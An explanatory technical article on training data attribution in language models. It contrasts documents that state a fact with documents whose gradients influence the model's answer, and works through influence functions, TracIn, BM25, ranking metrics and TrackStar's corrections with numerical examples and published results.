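# Influential training documents versus documents that state a fact

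## Two ways to link a fact to training documents

Training data attribution methods link a model's output to particular examples in its training data. For a language model, a program that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, those examples are documents such as web pages, encyclopedia articles and forum posts. Researchers hope to use these links to debug wrong answers, choose better training data and find out where an answer came from. Factual questions are a convenient test case because the obvious guess is that the documents that matter are the ones that state the fact.

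Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, used 5,415 factual queries and a language model with 8 billion parameters. One query is about the genre of *21st Century Breakdown*, an album by the rock band Green Day, and the answer is "punk rock". We can look for training documents that state this fact, or for documents that moved the model towards answering "punk rock". Someone could find the first kind with a search engine, without running the model. The second kind depends on what happened during training, so reading the documents is not enough to identify them.

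### Facts, support and influence

Chang and colleagues take their facts from T-REx, a dataset that pairs sentences from Wikipedia with the facts they express. Each fact is a triple of an entity, a relation and a second entity. The album's genre becomes (*21st Century Breakdown*, genre, punk rock), and Carleton College's location becomes (Carleton College, country, USA). For each of 97 relations, the researchers wrote a template that turns a triple into a prompt with the last entity missing, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". A query consists of one such prompt and one answer. The main experiments use the correct answer even when the model would give a different one, since researchers can study what made any answer more or less likely.

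A text entails a statement if anyone who accepts the text must also accept the statement. A *supporting document* is a training document that states or entails the queried fact. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Barack Obama's birthplace. "Obama was born in Hawaii" states the fact, while "Obama was born in Honolulu" entails it, given that Honolulu is in Hawaii. An article that calls Green Day a punk band does not entail the genre of a particular Green Day album, because a punk band can record other kinds of music.

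Nobody can apply this definition by hand to millions of documents, so researchers use approximations. In the T-REx experiments, Chang and colleagues count a sentence as supporting a fact if the dataset's annotations for both entities and the relation all fall within it, or if it names both entities and the surrounding Wikipedia abstract contains the fact. This gives an average of 2.5 supporting sentences per fact, out of 19.6 million. C4, the collection of 365 million web documents used to train their model, has no such annotations, so they give each retrieved document and the query to a separate language model specialised in judging entailment and accept any document that scores at least 0.50.

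An *influential document* is a training document whose presence in training changes the probability that the model gives to the answer. This definition is counterfactual. If the model were trained twice, once on the whole corpus and once without a single web page, the influence of that page would be the difference between the probabilities of "punk rock" in the two runs. Retraining the model for every page in a corpus of hundreds of millions is impractical. The results would also be hard to interpret because training involves chance. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) notes that two runs on identical data can produce models that behave noticeably differently. Researchers therefore estimate influence, and the estimates that matter most here are *gradient-based scores*.

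The documents that state a fact can differ from those that influence a model's prediction of it. A record review that calls *21st Century Breakdown* punk rock is a supporting document regardless of its effect on the model, which may be almost zero if the corpus contains a hundred other reviews that describe the album the same way. An interview about the band's punk roots that never mentions the album is not a supporting document, but it could make the model more likely to produce "punk rock" after the album's title.

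Support and influence are easy to confuse because papers use "attribution" and "proponent" in different ways. Chang and colleagues use "attribution" only for support. In their slides for a conference talk on the same paper, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025) say a document has "factual attribution" if and only if it entails the fact, and "influence" if and only if training on it raises the answer's probability. Park and colleagues use "data attribution" for methods that score each training example by its importance to the model's output, which is influence. The field's name, "training data attribution", covers work on both. Akyürek and colleagues use "true proponents" for sentences that express the fact, while Chang and colleagues use "proponents" for the documents a method ranks highest, whether or not they express the fact. It is clearer to keep "training data attribution" as the name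 of the field, use "support" and "influence" for the two relations, and call a document near the top of a method's list a *top-ranked document*.

### Estimating influence from gradients

The *loss* of a model on a text measures how badly the model predicts it. It is the sum of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each correct token. If the model gives "punk rock" a probability of 0.25, the loss is about 1.39; at 0.5 it is about 0.69. The *gradient* of the loss is a list with one number for each of the model's parameters, which are the adjustable numbers that training sets. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. Training lowers the loss by moving the parameters in many small steps against the gradient.

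Comparing gradients gives a rough estimate of influence with little compute. A document's gradient shows how training on it would change the model's parameters, and the query's gradient shows which changes would make the answer more likely. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the document probably made the answer more likely. Chang and colleagues compute the query's loss on only the answer's tokens, but sum a training document's loss over all of its tokens.

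Influence functions, a tool from the statistics of the 1970s that Koh and Liang brought to neural networks in 2017, make this idea precise. The question is what would happen to the loss on the query if one document had counted slightly more in training. Akyürek and colleagues describe the calculation in two steps: estimate how the final parameters would shift, then estimate how that shift would change the loss on the query. The result is

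I(z, q) = −∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Here z is the training document, q is the query, and θ̂ stands for the model's parameters at the end of training. L is the loss and ∇L is its gradient, so the formula contains one gradient for the query and one for the document. H is the *Hessian*, a square table of second derivatives that records how quickly each entry of the training loss's gradient changes as each parameter changes, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. The raised T means to multiply the two lists on either side entry by entry and add up the products, which is called a *dot product*.

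The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The document's gradient describes how extra weight on the document would push the parameters. The inverse Hessian, with the minus sign, turns that push into a shift in the parameters. The query's gradient then turns the shift into a change in the query's loss. A negative result means the loss would fall and the answer would become more likely. Methods that rank documents drop the minus sign so that the most helpful documents get the highest scores.

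The blog post *Explaining TrackStar from Right to Left* introduces the method of Chang and colleagues and describes the Hessian's role in terms of stability. In directions where the loss curves sharply, a gradient goes out of date almost as soon as the parameters begin to move, while in flatter directions it stays accurate for longer. The inverse Hessian gives the flatter directions more weight than the sharply curved ones.

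The derivation assumes that the loss is convex, which means roughly bowl-shaped with a single lowest level, and that training has reached the bottom. Neither assumption holds for a large language model. The formula also requires inverting the Hessian, which is infeasible because the Hessian of a model with 8 billion parameters would have 64 quintillion entries. In practice, every influence function for a large language model therefore approximates a formula whose assumptions do not hold.

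TracIn, a method that Pruthi and colleagues published in 2020, avoids the Hessian by following training as it happened. Suppose that at step t the model trains on document z. The parameters then move a small distance against the gradient of z. To a first approximation, the loss on the query falls by that small distance multiplied by the dot product of the two gradients. So the score for the step, leaving out the size of the step, is

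I_t(z, q) = ∇L(q, θ_t)ᵀ ∇L(z, θ_t)

where θ_t stands for the parameters at step t and the other symbols mean what they did before. The total score of a document is the sum over all the steps in which the model trained on it. A positive score means that these steps lowered the loss on the query. Since nobody saves the parameters at every step, researchers compute the sum over a few saved copies of the model, or checkpoints, instead; Akyürek and colleagues use three.

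The two formulas can rank documents differently even in a model with only two parameters. If the query's gradient is (2, 1) and two documents have gradients (1, 1) and (3, −4), the plain dot products are 2 + 1 = 3 and 6 − 4 = 2, so the first document ranks higher. If the loss curves four times as sharply along the second parameter as along the first, the inverse Hessian divides the second parameter's contributions by four. The scores become 2 + 0.25 = 2.25 and 6 − 1 = 5, so the second document ranks higher.

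Although the literature calls both results influence, TracIn and the influence function differ in what they measure as well as in their arithmetic. Akyürek and colleagues describe TracIn as a way to assign credit and the influence function as a way to estimate a counterfactual. Suppose that a hundred pages call the album punk rock, and that the model answers correctly and confidently after training on ten of them. TracIn assigns most of the credit to those ten, because the loss on the query fell during the steps that used them. The influence function measures what would change if one of the ten had counted slightly more or less. That change is close to zero, because the other ninety-nine pages would make up for it.

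Neither formula contains a term for whether the document states the fact, and for factual questions this matters more than how the formulas differ. A document scores well whenever training on it would push the parameters in a direction that also suits the query, for whatever reason. Methods used in practice add corrections to the raw product, mostly to stop long or unusual documents from dominating, but these corrections do not test for meaning either.

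### BM25, a search formula that ignores the model

To judge how well gradient-based scores find supporting documents, researchers need something to compare them with. The usual choice is BM25, a standard formula from the search-engine literature of the 1990s. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the query, and it gives rare words more weight. In its common form the score of a document d for a query q is

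BM25(d, q) = Σ w(t) · f(t, d) · (k + 1) / [ f(t, d) + k · (1 − b + b · |d| / avg) ]

The sum runs over the words t in the query. f(t, d) is the number of times t occurs in document d, |d| is the document's length, and avg is the average document length in the collection. The user chooses the constants k and b. The constant k controls how quickly repetition stops adding to the score. A second "punk" adds less than the first, and a twentieth adds almost nothing. The constant b controls how much the formula penalises long documents, which contain more words of every sort.

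The weight w(t) depends on how many documents contain the word. With N documents in the collection, n of which contain t, a usual choice is

w(t) = log[ 1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) ]

In a collection of a million documents, a word that occurs in half gets a weight of about 0.7, and a word that occurs in only one gets about 13.4. So in the album query, "Breakdown" gets far more weight than "is" or "the". Akyürek and colleagues search with the prompt and the answer together, so the words of the answer count too.

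BM25 ignores word order and grammar, so a page that denies that the album is punk rock can score as well as one that affirms it. It also uses nothing from the language model, so its ranking would be the same for a large model, a small one, or one that had never seen the corpus. That makes BM25 a fair baseline for finding supporting documents, but it cannot detect what a particular model learned from them. Chang and colleagues add a second baseline, Gecko, a text-embedding model that is also separate from the model under study. Gecko compares documents by meaning and does not depend on shared words.

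### Scoring a ranking

Two measures from search research tell how well a ranking finds supporting documents. *Mean reciprocal rank*, or MRR, looks only at the first supporting document in each list. If it stands at rank 1 the query scores 1, at rank 2 it scores 1/2, at rank 10 it scores 1/10, and MRR is the average over all queries:

MRR = (1/|Q|) · Σ 1/rank(q)

where Q is the set of queries, |Q| is their number, and rank(q) is the position of the first supporting document for query q. *Recall@10* looks at the top ten places, and here usage varies. Chang and colleagues count the share of queries with at least one supporting document in the top ten. Akyürek and colleagues follow the older convention from search research and count what share of a query's supporting documents the top ten contains.

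Take three queries, A, B and C, with invented rankings:

| Query | Rank of first supporting document | 1/rank | Any supporting document in top ten? | Supporting documents in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.00 | yes | 2 of 2 |
| B | 4 | 0.25 | yes | 1 of 4 |
| C | 20 | 0.05 | no | 0 of 1 |
| Average | | MRR = 0.43 | Recall@10 = 0.67 | Recall@10 = 0.42 |

The same three lists give a Recall@10 of 0.67 under one convention and 0.42 under the other, so figures from different papers can't be compared directly. The older convention also limits the maximum score, because if a fact has forty supporting documents, even a perfect top ten contains only a quarter of them. MRR depends heavily on the very top of the list. A drop from rank 1 to rank 2 lowers a query's score by 0.5, while a drop from rank 20 to rank 40 lowers it by 0.025.

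Both measures also depend on how many documents are ranked. To save computation, Akyürek and colleagues rank only a pool of documents for each query. The pool contains all the supporting documents, the 100 best matches by BM25, 100 random examples with the same answer and 100 random examples of any kind. Leaving out other documents can only move supporting documents up the ranking, so the MRR from such a pool is an upper limit on the MRR for the full collection. Chang and colleagues rank all 19.6 million T-REx sentences and, in a separate experiment, all 365 million documents of C4.

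MRR and Recall@10 measure support. A method that found the most influential documents would get a poor MRR if those documents did not state the fact. Measuring influence requires changing the training and examining the model again, which researchers have done in two ways.

The *tail-patch test* starts from the finished model, takes one more training step on a single retrieved document, and measures the change in the probability of the answer. Chang and colleagues average this change over the ten top-ranked documents for each query and then over all queries.

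In the *removal test*, researchers instead delete chosen documents from the training data, retrain the model without them, and measure how far its accuracy on the queried facts falls. Park and colleagues apply the test to fine-tuning, a second, much shorter round of training, because repeating the first round would cost too much.

Both tests are imperfect measures of influence over a whole training run, but they are based on the model's behavior rather than on what the documents state.

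### A mismatch and three explanations

Gradient-based scores often do not rank the documents that state a fact highest. They also give high ranks to documents that share the query's wording, mention another entity of the same type, or contain the answer string in an unrelated context. If a model learned each fact mainly from documents that state it, searching for supporting documents and searching for influential ones would find much the same documents, and a good gradient-based score would rank the supporting documents at the top.

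Researchers have offered three explanations for the mismatch, and each could account for part of it. Chang and colleagues argue that much of the mismatch is real, because documents that do not state a fact still influence the model's answer, for instance by making a common answer more likely in general. Akyürek and colleagues attribute more of it to the scores, which can miss the documents that taught a fact, especially when the model already knows the fact and its gradients have shrunk to almost zero. Park and colleagues, whose own method did badly at finding supporting documents, argue that the test is flawed, because the documents that a benchmark labels as the source of a fact may not be the ones the model learned it from.

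## Why gradient scores favour shared wording, entity types and answers

Gradient-based scores rank some other documents above the supporting ones. Much of this follows from the arithmetic of gradients alone, which is easiest to see in the last layer of a language model.

### The gradient of the output layer

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the *hidden state*, h. The model's last layer, the *output layer*, is a table W with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's row with h is that token's raw score, and the softmax function turns the raw scores into probabilities. The list of these probabilities is p, the correct next token is y, and e_y is a list with a 1 in position y and a 0 everywhere else.

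The gradient of the loss with respect to W is then

∇L = (p − e_y) hᵀ

The list p − e_y is the *prediction error*. Each wrong token's entry is the probability the model gave it, and the correct token's entry is its probability minus one. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes with that token's raw score. The raw score changes with the token's row in W at a rate given by h. Multiplying the two rates gives a table the same shape as W, in which each row is h times that token's entry in the error.

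Now take a second example with its own error, p′ − e_y′, and its own hidden state, h′. The dot product of the two gradients splits into two factors:

∇L · ∇L′ = [(p − e_y) · (p′ − e_y′)] × (h · h′)

The factor in square brackets is the *error similarity*, and h · h′ is the *context similarity*. A document therefore scores well if it puts the model in a hidden state similar to the one the query produces and the model also makes a similar error in predicting what comes next. Sentences that share a template, such as "was born in the city of", tend to produce similar hidden states whoever they are about. The person's name affects the score only by changing the hidden state or the error.

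The error similarity explains why gradient scores favour examples that share an answer string. If two examples have the same correct token, every term in the error similarity is positive or zero, because the two entries for that token are both negative, making their product positive, and all the other entries are probabilities. If the correct tokens differ, the terms for those two tokens are negative, because each example raises the probability of its own correct token and lowers the probability of the other example's.

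Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, derive the same product and also measure how similar hidden states are in practice. They compared about 5,000 pairs of tokens from ten GSM8K problems, which are school arithmetic, and ten MMLU questions, which are multiple-choice exam questions. Although the two sets have little in common, most of the similarities were positive in models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and OLMoE families. So the errors mostly determine whether a score is positive or negative, and the contexts determine how large it is.

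### A worked example with three cities

In an invented example, the vocabulary contains only Paris, Rome and Berlin, and the query is about where a certain novelist was born. The correct answer is Paris, but the model gives Rome a higher probability. Document A uses the query's template for another person who was also born in Paris. Document B states the queried fact in other words ("the novelist, a native of"), and the model already gives Paris a high probability after that phrase.

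| Text | Probabilities (Paris, Rome, Berlin) | Prediction error | Context similarity to query | Error similarity to query | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | (−0.8, 0.5, 0.3) | | | |
| Document A | (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) | (−0.7, 0.4, 0.3) | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Document B | (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | (−0.1, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

Document A scores more than ten times as high as document B, the only document that states the fact. Most of the difference comes from the prediction errors. The model gives Paris a probability of 0.9 in document B, so little error remains, an effect called saturation. Even a context similarity of 1 would raise document B's score only to 0.12.

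A common remedy is to divide each gradient by its length, so that the score is the *cosine* of the angle between the gradients and depends only on their directions. If all the hidden states already have length one, document A scores about 0.90 and document B about 0.59. This removes the penalty for being well predicted, since the two documents' errors now match the query's almost equally well (0.998 and 0.990). Document A still scores higher because its wording is closer to the query's. If document B's context similarity were 0.95 instead of 0.6, it would score 0.94 and rank first.

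Document A's high score is correct. For this output layer, one small training step on document A would raise the probability of Paris after the query more than an equal step on document B would. The score measures the effect of training from the model's current state, and the model may have learned the fact from document B much earlier.

### When a document with a different answer helps

A document with the wrong answer can also score well. Take a vocabulary of Paris, Rome and "the", and suppose that the model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 after both the query and the document. The query's answer is Paris. The document uses the same template, but its answer is Rome. The errors are (−0.9, 0.1, 0.8) and (0.1, −0.9, 0.8), so the error similarity is

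−0.09 − 0.09 + 0.64 = +0.46

The correct next word is a different city in each text, which lowers the score by 0.18. The score rises by 0.64 because "the" is wrong in both. Training on the sentence about Rome would make Paris more likely after the query, because the model would learn that a city name comes next.

The benefit lasts only until the model has learned that. If the probabilities become 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, the same calculation gives about −0.49, and the sentence about Rome now makes Paris less likely. In this small vocabulary, if the two cities are equally likely, the sign changes when the probability of "the" falls to about 0.58. So a document can help with a fact early in training and hurt later, and a score from a single checkpoint measures only one of those effects.

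Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, which weakens the effect in the output layer. If the 0.8 were spread evenly over eight unsuitable words, their combined contribution would drop from 0.64 to 0.08 and the error similarity would be −0.10. The preference for documents with the right type of entity must therefore come mostly from layers below the output layer.

### Many tokens and many layers

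Each layer of a language model contains tables of weights that work much like W. A table takes in a list of numbers a and puts out another list. During training an error signal δ travels back from the output, and the gradient of the table is δaᵀ, which again has the form of an error multiplied by an input. Gradients of different tokens add up, and so do the contributions of different tables. The dot product for a whole query and a whole document is therefore

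score = Σ (δ · δ′) × (a · a′)

where the sum runs over all the weight tables and over every pairing of a position in the query with a position in the document.

The prompt's words contribute to this sum even though researchers usually compute the query's loss on the answer alone. The model predicts the answer from the prompt by passing information between positions, and the error signal travels back along the same paths. Each word of the prompt therefore receives its own error signal, which can match the signal at a similar word in the document. A long document has many more tokens to pair with the query's than a short one, so weak matches can add up to a high score and outweigh a few informative tokens.

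Weighting each token by its error is essential to this sum, as a result from Chang and colleagues illustrates. TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, uses the gradient of log(p/(1 − p)) instead of the gradient of the loss, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. Multiplying each token's gradient by p − 1 recovers the loss gradient. Without this factor, a token with a probability of 0.99 counts 100 times as much as it does in the loss gradient, and a token at 0.2 counts only 1.25 times as much. TRAK applies a single average factor to the whole document. Chang and colleagues got an MRR of 0.001 on T-REx with the average factor, and 0.122 when they applied the factor token by token.

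Entity types affect gradient scores through the rows of the output layer. The error signal that reaches the layers below is Wᵀ(p − e_y), a sum of the rows of W weighted by the errors. Suppose, in another invented example, that the rows are (1, 0.3) for Paris, (1, −0.3) for Rome, and (−1, 0) for each of the eight unsuitable words. If every word has a probability of 0.1, the query's signal is (−1.6, −0.3) and the signal of the sentence about Rome is (−1.6, 0.3). Their dot product is +2.47, although comparing the errors directly gave −0.10. The rows for Paris and Rome are alike, so changing the layers below to favour Rome mostly favours cities in general. Even when the model expects a city and divides 0.9 of the probability equally between Paris and Rome, the product is only slightly negative, at −0.05.

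### Shared vocabulary and deeper similarity

Ren and colleagues separate these two routes. Their direct term is the product for the output layer, the error similarity multiplied by the similarity of the final hidden states. Their second term covers the rest of the network. It multiplies the similarity of the errors after they have passed through W by the sum of the hidden-state similarities in all the earlier layers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B they found substantial overlap between the output rows of different task-related tokens, which the Paris and Rome example requires.

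To see what the second term adds, they used translations, which keep the same meaning but share little vocabulary with the original. They translated 50 GSM8K problems and 40 medical questions from MMLU into Chinese, French, Korean and Spanish, and tested whether each method could pick out the four translations of an English original. The overlap between the model's most likely tokens for an original and for its translations averaged less than 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1.

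| Method, on Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy on MMLU | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.025 | 0.020 |
| Similarity of final hidden states, averaged over each text | 0.125 | 0.085 |
| Direct term | 0.488 | 0.445 |
| Direct term plus second term | 0.625 | 0.600 |
| HyperINF, an influence-function method | 0.694 | 0.370 |

The second term raised accuracy on both sets, as it did for the two other models in the same test. Gradient products can therefore link texts that share meaning without sharing words. However, the direct term also contains the similarity of the final hidden states, so its score of 0.445 on GSM8K does not measure shared vocabulary alone. A translated arithmetic problem also probably shares numerals with the original. In a related test, in which a model had to retrieve a translated problem from a shared memory, the second term helped two Llama models but made two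 Qwen models miss one or two more queries each.

Another of their experiments is more relevant to the problem with factual queries. It used ten kinds of sentence transformation, with 100 examples of each, and counted every example of the same kind as a correct match. The direct term had a recall of 0.989, compared with 0.148 for plain similarity of hidden states. Grouping examples by task is useful for choosing training data, but it makes the source of a fact harder to find, because the score will also group sentences that give different people's birthplaces.

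The second term is an approximation. Before the model had trained on any of the new data, the estimates were roughly the right size, but their signs matched the sign of the exact gradient product about as often as chance would predict. About 100 training steps on similar data fixed most of this sign error. The split between the two routes is therefore better evidence of where similarity comes from than of whether a particular document helps or hurts.

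### Same-answer examples in an earlier benchmark

When Akyürek and colleagues built their benchmark for tracing facts in 2022, they included examples with the same answer as the query in each pool of candidates, because the methods they tested tended to retrieve them. Their set-up encourages this because each training example is a sentence with one entity blanked out, and the model's loss covers only the missing words. The error at the output therefore comes only from the answer, whereas the loss on a web page covers all its tokens.

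The benchmark's Random-Target baseline gives the same score to every example with the right answer and zero to the rest. Its MRR for supporting sentences was 0.15. TracIn reached 0.49 with fine-tuning checkpoints and 0.62 with checkpoints from the original training, so it does much more than match answers.

An appendix table breaks the results down by whether a retrieved example shares the query's subject, predicate (the relation) or object. The column headings appear to be in the wrong order. The Random-Target baseline uses only the answer, which is the object in the sample queries, yet it scores 0.98 under "Subject" and 0.64 under "Object". A second table, for facts the model learned in its original training, shows the same pattern. The figures make sense if "Subject" means the object, "Object" means the predicate and "Predicate" means the subject. This reading is an inference from the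 baseline, and the table below depends on it.

| MRR of the first example that shares the query's ... | answer (headed "Subject") | relation (headed "Object") | entity (headed "Predicate") | whole fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-Target | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| TracIn, fine-tuning checkpoints | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| TracIn, original training checkpoints | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

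On this reading, TracIn with fine-tuning checkpoints almost always ranks an example with the right answer first and usually ranks one with the right relation near the top, but the entity is often wrong. Multiplying error similarity by context similarity would produce this pattern. The score in the first column is high partly because at least about a third of each pool shares the answer. A random order would already give an MRR of roughly 0.55 there.

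The best results for TracIn came from the gradients of a single layer, the *embedding layer*, which is a table at the model's input with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. A row affects the model's output only if its token occurs in the text, so its gradient is zero for every text without that token. TracIn multiplies the gradients of two texts, so when it uses this layer alone, only tokens that occur in both texts contribute to the score.

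*First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) had already recommended the embedding layer for models that classify text. It argues that scores from later layers overestimate influence because of what it calls a cancellation effect. It also notes that the embedding gradient reflects more than which words appear, since the error signal passes through the whole network to reach the input. A token shared by two examples counts for more if it played a similar part in both predictions. Akyürek and colleagues give the same reason for TracIn's success with the embedding layer, but they call the result surprising because most earlier work had used only the last layer.

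Some of their sample retrievals still look like word matches. For the query "Kenneth Leighton plays", with the answer "piano", TracIn's top three were sentences about a pupil of Leighton Park School, a priest called Kenneth Bray and a church on Leighton Road. None has "piano" as its answer, but all share part of the musician's name. The embedding layer may have done best in this benchmark partly because supporting sentences usually repeat the name in the query.

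The term for shared tokens in Ren and colleagues' formula has almost no effect by comparison. Rankings with and without it usually correlate at more than 0.999. The two findings are compatible because Ren and colleagues add the term to contributions from every other layer, which can be much larger, while Akyürek and colleagues used the embedding gradients on their own. Word overlap can therefore help find supporting documents even if it makes up only a small part of the full gradient product.

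On the same benchmark, Akyürek and colleagues tried adding a single shared token, which marks the end of the text, to the answer of every example. This lowered TracIn's MRR by 0.25 with checkpoints from the model's original training. They attribute the drop to that training, in which the model learned to fill several blanks in a row and so did not expect the text to stop after one answer. In terms of the product above, every example then had the same large error in a similar place, so every example resembled every query.

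### How TrackStar corrects the raw product

TrackStar, the method of Chang and colleagues, is largely a set of corrections for unwanted similarities of this kind. It replaces the raw gradient of each text z with a corrected version and then takes a dot product:

I(z, q) = Ḡ(z) · Ḡ(q)

Ḡ(z) = G(z) / ‖G(z)‖

G(z) = R^(−1/2) P [∇L(z) / √V]

The formula for G(z) starts on the right with the loss gradient, ∇L(z).

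Some parameters have large gradients for almost any text, and a few of them could dominate every dot product. Dividing by √V reduces their influence. V holds an estimate of each parameter's average squared gradient (its second moment). The researchers did not have to compute these estimates separately because Adafactor, the algorithm that adjusted the parameters during training, already keeps them.

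P shrinks the gradient from billions of numbers to 65,536 by multiplying it with random numbers in a way that roughly preserves dot products. This makes the method practical but does not improve the ranking. The index for C4 still takes 87 terabytes, and results for the 8-billion-parameter model were still improving at the largest projection size that memory allowed. All 65,536 numbers come from the model's inner layers, so the embedding layer, which did best for Akyürek and colleagues, is not used directly.

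R stands in for the Hessian. It records which directions are common among a collection of gradients, and multiplying by R^(−1/2) weakens those directions. Chang and colleagues first computed R from the training documents alone, as earlier methods had done, and found that the top-ranked documents still largely imitated the template of the prompts. They therefore mixed in a second table, computed from the queries:

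R = λ R_eval + (1 − λ) R_train

The queries use a limited set of templates, so the directions that belong to the templates stand out in R_eval. Chang and colleagues set λ so that the correction weakens about 1,000 of the 65,536 components, which meant λ = 0.90 for the T-REx sentences and λ = 0.99 for C4. R_eval alone would overcorrect by also magnifying components that are rare among the queries.

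As an invented example, suppose each gradient has two components, the first for the template and the second for the fact. The query's gradient is (3, 1), a sentence that shares only the template has (3, 0), and a supporting sentence with different wording has (1, 1). Their cosines with the query are 0.95 and 0.89, so the template match ranks higher. If the correction divides the first component by three, the query becomes (1, 1), the template match (1, 0) and the supporting sentence (0.33, 1). The cosines are then 0.71 and 0.89, so the supporting sentence ranks higher.

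The last step divides each corrected gradient by its length, ‖G(z)‖, as in the example with three cities. This reduces the advantage of documents with large gradients. It also means that a document ranks high if its effect on the query is large relative to its effect on the model's predictions overall, even if its absolute effect is modest.

Chang and colleagues added the corrections in turn and tested each version on the full set of T-REx sentences:

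| Corrections | MRR | Recall@10 | Change in answer's probability (tail-patch test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.064 | 0.114 | +0.35% |
| Unit length | 0.266 | 0.358 | +0.65% |
| Unit length and R from training documents | 0.290 | 0.399 | +0.85% |
| Unit length and second moments | 0.300 | 0.413 | +0.71% |
| All three, with R from training documents | 0.295 | 0.406 | +0.87% |
| All three, with the mixed R (TrackStar) | 0.365 | 0.496 | +0.90% |

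Scaling gradients to unit length makes the largest difference. On C4, where documents vary far more in length, MRR was 0.003 without it and 0.252 with it. The effect was less consistent on the benchmark of Akyürek and colleagues, where removing it lowered TracIn's MRR by 0.33 with checkpoints from the original training, but by only 0.03 with those from fine-tuning, which is within the margin of error. Second moments and the ordinary R have much the same effect, and using both gives no higher MRR than using one. The mixed R then raises MRR by 0.07. Part of that gain may come from tuning, since Chang and colleagues computed R_eval from the test queries and compared several values of λ.

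The last column of the table is harder to explain. The tail-patch result rose when the corrections pushed template matches down the list, even though documents that match the template ought to make the answer more likely, as the sentence about Rome did. Chang and colleagues conclude that the corrections mainly remove noise. At least some of the template matches at the top of the uncorrected lists were therefore there by accident and did little to make the answer more likely.

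Whether a shared direction is noise depends on the question. Someone studying how the model learned to complete such prompts at all would want to keep the template directions, which get in the way when tracing the source of one fact. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing what to weaken is somewhat subjective, and they used the ordinary R for their other tasks, such as arithmetic and story writing. *Explaining TrackStar from Right to Left* includes a toy model that recognises handwritten digits, meant as an aid to intuition and not as evidence. The ordinary R made that model's scores worse, probably because the directions that many images share are the ones that identify the digit.

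Even after all the corrections, documents that match a query's template, entity type or answer can still rank highly. For the prompt "Disneyland is named after", with the answer "Walt Disney", TrackStar's top-ranked document in C4 begins "Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw", which shares the template but not the answer. For a query about the country of the Munich Symphony Orchestra, the top-ranked document was a listing for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. When the model wrongly gave English as the language of "Présent", the third-ranked document was a page that repeatedly states that an entry is available only in English and other languages. Across all queries, 62% of the documents in TrackStar's top ten contained at least part of the answer's name. That figure includes documents that state the fact, and many web pages would contain answers such as "English" or "United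 States" by chance.

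## The view that documents which do not state a fact really shape the answer

Documents that share only a name, a phrase or an answer with the query still rank highly after TrackStar's corrections. Chang and colleagues argue that many of them should rank highly, because training on them makes the answer more likely. In their conference slides, they conclude that the examples that entail a fact are not necessarily the ones that do most to make a model express it. They base this on an experiment with an entire training corpus and suggest how a document could help without stating the fact.

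### An experiment on a whole training corpus

Chang and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model from scratch with two passes through the English part of C4, which contains 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. They used no other training text, so anything the model learned about a fact had to come from those passages, and they could score every one.

They drew their 5,415 queries from a set of 1.2 million facts. They sorted the facts into six ranges by the number of C4 passages that mention both entities, from fewer than ten to hundreds of thousands, and took up to 1,000 facts from each range. They also limited how often the same answer could appear, so that "USA" and "English" would not dominate. If anything, this limit weakens the evidence for their view, because a model's tendency to give common answers should matter most for the facts that the limit excludes.

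The researchers also trained models with 154 million and 1 billion parameters, and they limited the number of facts that all three models got wrong. The largest model answered 32.4% of the facts correctly before this selection and about 71% after it. The results therefore mostly describe facts the model can already complete.

Earlier studies of models with billions of parameters scored only a small part of the training corpus, for fewer than 100 queries each. Others first narrowed the candidates by searching for documents that shared words with the query. Such a search would discard many of the disputed documents, since a page about how some other town got its name may share no rare words with the query.

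The number of candidates can also change how good a method looks. When Chang and colleagues ran TRAK with 300 distractors for each query, as earlier work had done, it reached an MRR of 0.401. When they ranked all 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences from T-REx, its MRR fell to 0.001.

### Effects on the answer

The researchers ranked the Wikipedia sentences and the C4 passages separately. For each ranking, they measured how high the supporting documents ranked (MRR) and how much the top ten documents raised the answer's probability (the tail-patch test).

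| Documents chosen by | MRR, Wikipedia sentences | Tail-patch, Wikipedia sentences | MRR, C4 | Tail-patch, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |
| T-REx annotations (supporting sentences) | | +0.52% | | |

The tail-patch figures are in percentage points, so at +0.90%, an answer's probability would rise from 25% to 25.9%. Because the figures are averages, an individual document's effect can be smaller, negative or much larger.

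BM25 and Gecko find supporting sentences far more reliably than TrackStar does. However, a training step on one of TrackStar's sentences raises the answer's probability 2.2 times as much as a step on one of BM25's. A step on an annotated supporting sentence raises it by only 0.52%, so even a perfect search for sentences that state the fact would find texts with less effect on this test than TrackStar's.

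The supporting sentences in TrackStar's own lists are unlikely to explain its lead. The average fact in T-REx has 2.5 supporting sentences, so such sentences could fill at most about a quarter of a typical top ten. If the other sentences had no effect, each supporting sentence would have to raise the probability by 3.6 percentage points, seven times the average for annotated sentences. If the sampled facts are typical, most of the rise must come from sentences that T-REx does not mark as stating the fact. T-REx's automatic annotations contain errors, so some of those sentences may state it anyway.

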